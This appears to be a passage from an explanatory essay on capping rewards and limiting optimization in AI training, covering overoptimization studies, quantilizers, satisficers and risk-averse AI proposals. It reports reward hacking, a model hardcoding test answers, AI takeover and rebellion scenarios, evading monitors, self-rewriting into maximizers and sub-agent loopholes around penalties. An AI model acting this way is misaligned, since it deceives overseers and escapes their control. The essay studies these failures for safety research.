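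When every answer has reached the cap, regularization such as the KL penalty is the only remaining training signal. It pulls the policy back towards its starting point until some scores fall below the cap again. This usually helps, because it keeps the policy no further from its starting point than the score requires.

Errors in the critic's predictions can also change the policy. Suppose two answers both earn the maximum reward of 5, but the critic predicted 4.8 for one and 5.2 for the other. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Such errors may cancel out over many rounds, but meanwhile the reward does not correct the changes they cause.

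These changes are drift, in which the policy moves in a direction that the capped reward neither encourages nor prevents. In circumvention, training selects a behaviour because it earns more reward in a way that the cap does not limit. Neither requires the system to intend anything. A developer can tell them apart by checking whether the new behaviour earns more total reward than the old one. The clipped Atari agent's preference for frequent small rewards counts as circumvention by this test, although nobody meant the clip to restrain the agent.

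*CoRe* (2026) describes two problems in a language model that rewrites users' queries for a video search engine. The reward counted each rewritten query only up to a maximum length, because the search engine cut off the rest. The first problem was drift. The queries grew longer, but this could not be detected from the reward because text beyond the limit did not affect it. The second problem occurred within the limit, where the rewriting model learned to add phrases that covered several things the user might have meant. These phrases raised the reward because the model that judged relevance slightly favoured queries with more matching keywords. The length limit allowed enough text for these phrases but did not cause the rewriting model to add them.

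Some cases are harder to classify. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model rewarded only for choosing the correct label soon stopped improving, while its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The paper calls this reward hacking, but the reward itself does not favour brevity, because a correct label earns the same reward with a long explanation as with a short one. The researchers also changed the algorithm to reduce a length-related bias, which suggests the training method may have caused some of the shrinkage.

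Drift and circumvention call for different remedies. A developer can block circumvention by extending the cap to the uncapped route, for example by limiting an agent's total reward for a game instead of its reward for each event. Lowering the cap may not stop drift, because the reward is already flat. The developer has to measure the neglected quality separately and either stop training when it declines or start rewarding it. Rewarding it is also risky, because each added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

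## What happens when training is kept from optimizing too far?

Stopping training early enough can keep much of the benefit of optimizing for a flawed score and avoid much of the harm. The quality of a language model's answers often rises and then falls as training moves the model away from its starting point, so a developer can limit this movement instead of capping the reward. But the best stopping point is hard to find without some access to the true objective. KL divergence, the usual measure of movement, also does not always reflect changes that matter.

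### Penalties, early stopping and best-of-n

The simplest limit is early stopping: the developer ends training, or goes back to a saved version, before quality falls. For a KL penalty of strength β, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the policy that maximizes the penalized reward:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

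The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and is used here because the values must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to a model that can give only three answers, one of which is nonsense that the reward model scores too highly.

| Answer | Reward | Start | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 82% | 67% | 16% |
| Good | 1 | 9% | 14% | 18% | 12% |
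| Nonsense | 3 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 72% |
| KL divergence from the start | | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 2.84 |

As the penalty weakens, the good answer first becomes more common, then less common as nonsense replaces it. The penalty only sets how much a high reward can multiply an answer's starting probability, whether the answer is good or nonsense.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model itself unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization pressure. The standard formula for its KL divergence is

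KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is so unlikely that the same one rarely comes up twice in n attempts.

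### Measuring the rise and fall

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), an OpenAI paper that first appeared in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true preferences. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those choices, optimized language models against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

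They described the gold score R with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4) and returns to its starting level at d = 4 (a divergence of 16). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

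Although the KL penalty is popular, Gao and colleagues found that varying its strength did not change the gold score at any given distance from the start. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, so it had the same effect on quality as stopping early. It also raised the smaller reward model's score at a given distance, but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they used no explicit penalty in their other experiments.

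KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may be much too low or too high for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them by the score each was raising.

The gold model makes these experiments possible, but it probably makes overoptimization look milder than it is, because it resembles the reward models it trains and may share some of their mistakes. The set-up also cannot detect errors that human judges would make themselves, such as preferring an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

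### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect new preferences on the model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and then train the language model again. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. Going from one round to two would therefore add 0.69·b·d, while going from three to four would add only 0.29·b·d.

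Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, though a little remained in every version of the method, and for most versions the gains levelled off after three rounds. In the first round, the larger reward model's score (the "gold" score) fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that divergence.

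The best results came from training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and restarting the language model from its original state. When the researchers continued from the latest language model, it could not recover from overoptimization in earlier rounds. A developer who relies on early stopping therefore needs to keep a copy of the model from before it was overoptimized.

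New preferences do not always delay overoptimization for long. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores led to overoptimization within 200 training steps in every round. Each update realigned the reward model with the expert, but further training soon exploited the updated version too. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust.

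### Why a proxy first helps and then hurts

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why the true reward rises and then falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in which training tries to move the point. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the first steps raise both. Eventually the point reaches a face and can only slide along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may now lower the true reward.

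Suppose a warehouse robot has 60 minutes to shelve parcels. It takes two minutes to put a parcel on the right shelf and one minute to put it on a wrong shelf. The developer wants parcels on the right shelves, but the reward counts every parcel shelved. The robot starts out idle, so at first training can increase both kinds of placement equally, until the robot fills the hour by shelving 20 parcels correctly and 20 wrongly. After that, it can shelve more parcels only by replacing correct placements with twice as many wrong ones. If training continues to the end, the robot shelves 60 parcels, all wrongly.

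The explanation leads to a rule for early stopping. The developer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, where 0 degrees means that they rank all policies identically. Training should stop when

proxy gained per unit of change in the policy < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

In the robot example, with the two parcel counts as coordinates, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. Each unit of change gains 1.41 parcels while there is spare time, but only 0.45 once the hour is full. The rule therefore stops training at 20 correct parcels.

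Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents the true reward from falling, provided that the actual angle is no larger than θ. But the rule also requires training to stop as soon as any reward within the permitted angle might begin to fall. If the developer had wanted parcels on any shelf, stopping at 40 instead of 60 would have lost a third of the benefit.

The researchers tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids and decision trees. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when about four in five experiments would have shown no fall anyway. The rule makes more sense where a fall would do serious harm, or where the proxy is close to the true reward, since the losses were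 smaller when the angle between the two was small.

### A policy can stay close to its start and still go wrong

A KL limit relies on the assumption that a policy close to its starting point cannot do much damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption fails if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution is not, because its extremes become rare very quickly.

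The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the starting model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous, mistaken score. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³, and training raises that chance to 10/t. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average score for any large t. The last column shows the largest increase in the average that the same KL divergence would allow if scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

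| Extreme answers score above | Share at the start | Share after training | KL divergence | Largest gain with normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.07 |

If the policy chooses ever rarer and more extreme answers, it can keep its high average score while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. True quality barely changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before. A developer who watched only the score and the KL divergence would see a large improvement in the score and almost no divergence.

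The limit fails here because KL divergence averages the change over all the answers the new policy gives. A change that affects one answer in 10,000 hardly counts, even if it has made that answer 100 billion times more likely. Rényi divergence gives more weight to such large increases. At order 2, the three policies in the table have Rényi divergences of about 9, 12 and 16, so the policy that looks safest by KL divergence is the furthest from the starting policy by this measure.

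Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, compared KL and Rényi penalties on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made the reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of answers. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but generally rose and then levelled off under the Rényi penalty.

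The theorem is more reassuring when errors are light-tailed, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small increase in the average score. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues' own measurements suggest that real reward models may not have heavy tails. In the two open reward models they examined, scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

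Zhang and colleagues likewise report that common reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they also used an attack called TOMPA, which searches directly over sequences of tokens, the units of text a model processes. It can find nonsense that a reward model scores abnormally high. The attack hides the user's prompt from the reward model and bypasses the usual conversion to text, so ordinary training may never find such sequences. Still, a normal-looking sample of scores is weak evidence about the scores a targeted search could find.

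Light-tailed errors in the reward model would not make a KL limit sufficient either. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because answers that exploit the reward model also tend to be worse. They do not rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models. Their proof does not show that training would find the policies it describes, and they think the KL divergence is more likely to grow in practice.

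A ceiling on each answer's reward would block this route. A better measure of distance might also help, though the right limit could still differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the upper tail of the reward distribution separately for each prompt, because rare, extreme scores can dominate the choice of answer.

### Should developers set a limit on principle?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization even without evidence that quality has begun to fall. Their first premise is that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its stated objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are all finite. Their second premise is that the stated objective never fully captures what the developer wants.

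More optimization keeps helping if the true goal has heavier tails than the error in measuring it, but if the error has heavier tails, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Nobody can write the true goal down as a formula, so Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can know which case applies or locate the breaking point in advance. They add that capable systems may come to resist correction, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any objective. A developer who passed the breaking point might then be unable to go back.

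The claim that the breaking point cannot be found in advance faces a direct challenge from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, which derives a rule for setting the KL budget from the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

With M comparisons, a budget far below log M wastes information in the data, and one far above it risks overoptimization. Log M is 6.4 for 600 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data only about doubles the budget.

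The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. That peak grew with the data much as predicted, and the formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation.

This is good evidence about how the peak grows, but weaker evidence that a developer can locate it. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer without a trusted judge could not do. Their best-of-n tests stopped at n = 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8, so they could not test a budget of 12.6. The full rule also depends on how well preferences about one prompt carry over to other prompts, which the developer would have to estimate. The theory assumes normally distributed true rewards, so it does not show what happens when the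 tails are heavier.

Other methods also give partial warning. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ from a sample of expert judgements. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* reports that better reward models generally agree more closely and more robustly with the expert, and a developer can check this agreement before training. All these methods need some trusted access to the true goal. Maier and colleagues are right that developers cannot find the breaking point from the proxy alone, but developers usually have other information as well.

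In much ordinary training, developers don't need to know in advance when further optimization will start to lower quality. They can have people judge a sample of answers as training proceeds and restore an earlier version if quality falls. The case for limiting optimization on principle is strongest where this would fail, either because no judge can recognize the harm or because the first serious failure is irreversible. It therefore rests mainly on the prediction that systems will resist correction. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers dispute the reasoning behind that prediction.

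Their argument also doesn't establish where the limit should be. They propose stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but setting that margin requires an estimate of the point at which further optimization starts to do harm. Their other proposal is to restrict the model's capacity so that it cannot be optimized further. The little evidence available doesn't support this within the range tested. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both.

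## Can an AI agent be designed to stop at enough?

An AI agent can be given a goal that extra output doesn't advance, but most goals of this kind leave the agent something else to increase. An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a fixed target gains nothing from output beyond the target, but it always gains from being more certain of reaching it. Other designs weaken the pressure to maximize by having the agent pick at random among good actions or aim for a range of results. Recent proposals for risk-averse AI try to use the agent's shift towards certainty.

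These designs put the limit in the goal an agent uses to choose its actions, whereas a capped reward limits the signal used to train the agent.

### Satisficers and bounded utility

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that will do. In AI theory, a satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

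Unlike a satisficer, an agent with bounded utility still looks for the best option, but its utility stops rising at a ceiling. Suppose each agent can either make 100 paperclips for certain or take a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million paperclips and otherwise none. A satisficer that needs an expected 100 paperclips may take either option, because the gamble yields 1,000 on average. An agent that values paperclips only up to 100 rejects the gamble, because it rates the gamble at 0.1 and the sure thing at 100.

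A satisficer and an agent with bounded utility also differ in when they stop. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips. It stops once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because the expected number is then nine. An agent with bounded utility would continue, because it could still become more certain.

### A hundred paperclips

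Suppose an agent has a utility of 1 if at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability it assigns to having succeeded. It makes 100 paperclips, counts them and is 99% sure of the total. Assume each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Recounts | Chance of success | Gain from the last recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
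| 2 | 99.99% | 0.09 points |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.009 points |

The gains from counting the paperclips again shrink but never reach zero, and the agent has no competing goal. It also gains from guarding the paperclips against theft and from making a few thousand spares in case some are faulty. A target of exactly 100 would rule out the spares but not the counting or guarding.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a version with one million paperclips in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on the book, retells it with ten paperclips. The guide lists it under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most available resources into equipment for its goal at humanity's expense. It also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that such stories project a male drive for dominance onto intelligence. Bostrom's example requires only an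 agent that prefers a tiny gain to none, even if it has no drive for dominance.

People don't behave like this, because recounting would take time from other things they care about. Giving the agent several goals helps only while some of them remain unmet. Once it has probably met them all, it again has spare time to check.

Penalizing effort works better. If each recount lowers utility by 0.0005, the agent in the table stops after two, because a third would add only 0.00009. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent might use, or the agent will switch to whatever isn't penalized. A deadline also helps. If only the paperclips in the box at 5 p.m. count, nothing the agent does afterwards can raise its utility, although it may still grab resources before then. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related method, myopic training, in which outcomes beyond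 a limited time don't count, but warns that a naive version might produce agents that cannot plan far ahead.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

A satisficer has no reason to recount once its expected total is high enough. Armstrong's objection is that it also has no reason to avoid turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

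expected utility if a maximizer exists ≥ expected utility if a satisficer exists

An agent can therefore reach the threshold by creating a maximizer. This may be the simplest way if the task is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite its own code.

A commenter on the post described a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer who aims for nine paperclips on average, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect an average of nine, so Sally has to rewrite herself before the toss.

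She could avoid this by choosing a complete plan in advance ("refuse the first offer") instead of judging each move as it comes. She would then behave like a maximizer in the game, but when several plans reach the target, she could still choose among them without maximizing.

Another reply is that the title claims too much. A satisficer that can reach its threshold in ten ways, one of which is to become a maximizer, is indifferent between them. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. A designer could add a rule that favours the least disruptive option, but the agent's safety would then come from that rule, and the threshold would only leave the agent free to follow it.

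Other commenters wanted to put the limit inside the utility function. An agent that values paperclips only up to nine gains nothing by becoming one that wants as many as possible, since the new agent might gamble the nine away. Armstrong correctly answers that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility, so it would still have a reason to keep recounting its paperclips. A commenter also pointed out that either kind of agent might build a helper to gather resources, and the helper might continue after its maker is satisfied.

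### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that settles for less than the best in a more precise way. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1 and 1,000 equally likely actions, it chooses among the best 100, and each of these has a 1% chance of being picked instead of 0.1%.

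This selection limits how much harm the agent can do, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let p(a) be the chance of action a under the trusted distribution and P(a) its chance under the quantilizer. The top actions together had a probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their chances by q to make them add up to 1, and it gives all other actions a chance of zero. For every action, then,

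P(a) ≤ p(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

Suppose an action with a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen under the trusted distribution causes £100 million of damage, so its expected cost is £100. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes that action at most once in 10,000 decisions, so the expected cost is at most £10,000, or 100 times as much. A maximizer that mistakenly ranked the action first would take it every time. No other rule that keeps to this hundredfold limit for every possible cost achieves a higher expected utility, because a quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

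The limit restrains the paperclip agent's pursuit of certainty as well as quantity. Some careful office workers count a box of paperclips three times, so the quantilizer may too, but it will almost never buy a factory to guard against a miscount, because practically no office worker does. The limit also avoids a weakness of KL penalties, which restrain the average change in behaviour and can let one rare action become enormously more likely.

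*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea on a small grid. Up to four squares gave a true reward of 0.9, while a faulty square displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard learning method, settled on the faulty square. In one version, its displayed reward averaged 0.923 and its true reward was below 0.01. A quantilizing agent had a similar displayed reward but a much higher true reward, with more variation between runs. The set-up suited the quantilizing agent because only one square was faulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that most methods of this kind remain untested in the most advanced AI systems.

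### What weakens the guarantee

How much protection the bound gives depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. Suppose 0.5% of the actions in it are harmful and the agent's flawed utility ranks all of them at the top. The quantilizer then picks a harmful action 5% of the time with q = 0.1, half the time with q = 0.01, and always with q = 0.005. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. It also warns that developers can keep strengthening the selection to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

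Human behaviour is a natural starting distribution for a quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* explains that this choice assumes designers may leave some failures out of the stated goal, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. If people often do something harmful that the goal fails to penalize, a quantilizer may do it even more often. A distribution that treats every option as equally likely is worse, because it contains no information about what people consider normal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies quantilizers that use this kind of distribution, among other agents.

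Long sequences of decisions weaken the guarantee much faster. For example, suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in a row, each between two equally likely options, and harm results only if it picks the left-hand option every time. Under the trusted distribution, the chance of that is about one in a million. If the agent slightly prefers left and applies q = 0.5 to each decision separately, it picks left all 20 times. This only doubles the probability of each left-hand choice, but the doublings multiply, so the harmful sequence becomes about a million times as likely.

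Applying q = 0.5 once, to whole 20-step plans, would hold the risk to about two in a million. But the number of possible plans doubles with each step, so ranking them all soon becomes impractical. Deciding each step separately is safe enough if the steps don't affect one another and their costs add up, because the total cost is then at most 1/q times the original. It is dangerous when steps that are harmless alone cause harm together.

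Quantilizers partly answer Armstrong's objection. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely hand a task to a maximizer if doing so is very unusual in the trusted distribution. But *Embedded Agency* replies that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass its caution on to the agents it builds. How much this matters depends on the job, since a software engineer might build an optimizing agent on an ordinary working day, while an office worker almost never does.

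### Penalties on side effects

A side-effect penalty leaves the goal alone and charges the agent for changing other things. One version, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of unrelated goals, compared with doing nothing:

score = task reward − λ × (average change in ability to achieve the other goals)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and gains in ability count as much as losses. Suppose the paperclip agent could buy a wire factory to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009. The factory would also raise its ability to make staples from 0.2 to 0.7. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.05, which is larger than the gain, so the agent doesn't buy the factory. Recounting the paperclips barely changes what the agent can do, so it may keep recounting. The agent therefore still has an incentive to seek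 certainty, but the penalty steers it towards methods that have little effect on its other abilities.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a penalty of this type in a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The design also rewards honesty, but an honest message can leave out something crucial that the human cannot see. The penalty is meant to discourage irreversible actions that honesty alone would not prevent.

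The sub-agent objection is that the formula measures only the agent's own abilities. The paperclip agent could build a second robot that buys the factory, guards the paperclips and ignores all requests for staples. The agent's own ability to make staples would stay at 0.2, so it would incur no penalty, even though the second robot would have the power the agent was not supposed to acquire.

Counting the second robot's abilities would close this gap, but the designer would have to define what counts as another agent, which could be a program, a company or a person the first robot has persuaded to help. The penalty could instead cover all changes to the world, whoever makes them. It would then cover the second robot's actions, but also many of the task's useful effects, so the designer would have to specify which changes matter. The loophole exists, but a real system might not find it. Building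 the second robot takes many steps, and some of them might change the first robot's abilities enough to incur the penalty.

### Aiming for a range

An aspiration-based agent doesn't maximize its main goal. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that is given a set of acceptable results on several measures, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each, and must keep the expected totals inside that set.

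The agent first works out which expected totals it can still reach after each possible action. Suppose it needs an expected total of 100 paperclips. An old machine can deliver anything up to 80, and a new one anything from 50 to 500. The agent can use the new machine and aim for 100, or toss a coin to decide between using the old machine to aim for 80 and using the new one to aim for 120. After each step it works out a new aim for what remains. Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps the expected total within the set of acceptable totals if the goal is feasible and the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs.

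Many courses of action usually meet the goal, so the agent can choose a cautious one. Recounting brings no benefit, because it doesn't change the expected number of paperclips. But a coin toss between 0 and 200 paperclips would also meet the goal, because it averages 100. The designer can exclude it by adding a condition, such as at most a 5% chance of ending with fewer than 95. Unlike an agent that maximizes its chance of success, this one treats a 4% risk of failure as no better than 5%.

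This design comes closest of those discussed here to removing the pressure instead of moving it, but only if the conditions are easy to meet. If the designer allows only one failure in a billion, extreme measures may be the only way to comply, and the agent must take them. Rules for caution can also bring the pressure back. An agent that picks the action with the highest safety score is maximizing again, and the safety score is also a proxy.

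### Risk-averse AI

Some recent proposals apply a bounded utility to an AI's resources, such as money and computing power. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AI systems towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, and $394 already brings it to 0.98. The purpose is to make it cheap to pay an AI with unintended goals not to rebel. Suppose it sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance that people will really pay it $394 for cooperating. Rebellion is worth at most 0.50 and cooperation slightly more than that, so it cooperates. Spread over time, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

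Thornley and MacAskill thus use the shift from quantity to certainty deliberately, because it makes an AI prefer a likely small payment to an unlikely fortune. The proposal's main limit is that the same preference would lead an AI to rebel if it were more confident of winning than of being paid. They accept that extremely powerful systems might be that confident. An AI might also seek control to make catastrophes less likely. They answer that it could instead use its pay to soften a catastrophe, and would prefer this as long as it considered payment more likely than a successful takeover.

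Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because the AI would then prefer stealing a near-certain $10 to working for a less certain $394. Developers could pay the AI in points they control instead of money, which would cost almost nothing. But an AI that also valued paperclips without limit might still gamble on a takeover to get more paperclips.

Armstrong's objection has less force here. The AI already maximizes its expected utility, so it would gain nothing by becoming an agent that wants unlimited wealth. Thornley and MacAskill add that the AI lacks a common reason to revise its preferences, because they are consistent and so nobody could exploit it through a series of trades that leave it worse off.

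In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil these preferences in two Qwen and two Gemma language models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as though it always had that description in front of it. In one test question, the model had $70,000 and a choice of two bets. The first had a 14% chance of losing all the money and otherwise gained $28,000, while the second had a 22% chance of losing it all and otherwise gained $890,000. The target utility favours the first bet, which is smaller and safer.

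When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen models chose the option that the target utility favours 90% and 95% of the time, while models trained directly on the original questions did so 46% to 57% of the time. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model turned down even gambles that the target utility favours. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. The bets were hypothetical, so the results show that training can shift a stated attitude to risk, but not how an AI would act if it had a real chance to take control.

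### Satisfying cheap preferences

A developer could also satisfy an unwanted preference instead of trying to limit it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that has learned to want high scores from its graders and might cheat to get them, or disable the monitoring that would catch it. The developer could promise it a high score on every task unless someone catches it undermining human control, with a small bonus for good work. The paper compares this to hunger, because most people will steal food if they have no other way to eat, but few will if they are well fed.

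Satisfying one preference can leave another to dominate an AI's behavior. If 90% of an AI's motivation were for scores and 10% for power, satisfying the first would leave power as almost its only remaining aim, although the AI would still have its guaranteed scores to lose. Redwood Research therefore recommends the method mainly where easily satisfied preferences account for most of the AI's departure from its developers' intentions.

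Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. Under the proposal, the AI would choose between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of its favourite cheap outcome, and the payment would be adjusted until the AI was roughly indifferent. In a trial, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It may have none of the relevant kind, or it may have learned that developers disapprove of them, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

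## Which lessons from pay regulation carry over to AI systems?

Lessons about how agents redirect their effort carry over to AI training more readily than lessons about how banks restructure pay. The lessons about banks become relevant when an outsider limits what AI developers may do.

### A policy has no outside offer

Banks got around the EU bonus cap partly to keep staff who could leave. In AI training, the developer acts as both regulator and bank. The policy being trained has no salary that the developer could raise to offset a cap, and no rival can bid for it. Explanations based on competition for staff, such as Thanassoulis's, therefore don't apply to AI training.

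Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to a related difference. Employees have their own aims, so an employer has to give them a reason to pursue the employer's. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, and conflict arises only because the reward, like most contracts, is incomplete.

Employees also fill gaps in their contracts with common sense. Someone paid for each box they carry across a room will walk around a vase in the way, because if they broke it they could lose money, damage their reputation or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Similarly, a salesperson whose pay is capped knows that some ways of making up lost income are off limits, while an AI policy has only the restraints it learned in training. Language models have learned a lot about human norms from text, so they may behave more like the employee than the robot, but they won't necessarily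 act on those norms.

### Reward can shape a policy without being its goal

A bonus cap takes away something a banker wants, but capping a training reward may take nothing from the policy being trained. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in many set-ups "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot earns reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever led it to recognise the trash, approach it and put it away. After training, the robot may keep collecting trash without any reward.

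On this view, a policy can exploit a flawed reward without having reward as its goal. A coding model may write the expected test answers into its program because similar shortcuts scored well during training. A banker can change plans as soon as a cap is announced, but a policy of this kind changes only through further training under the cap.

Some models may be closer to the banker. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints (saved versions) of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. Such reasoning is evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it, since a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them. Also, when the grader rewards the right thing, a model seeking the grader's approval behaves exactly like one trying to do the task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief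 Updates* (2026) therefore changes a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, to create cases in which the two motives conflict.

According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, reward-seeking is increasing over time. If that continues, caps in AI training will become more comparable to caps on pay, because a reward-seeking model that learns of a cap could respond to it immediately.

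### Developers in the banks' place

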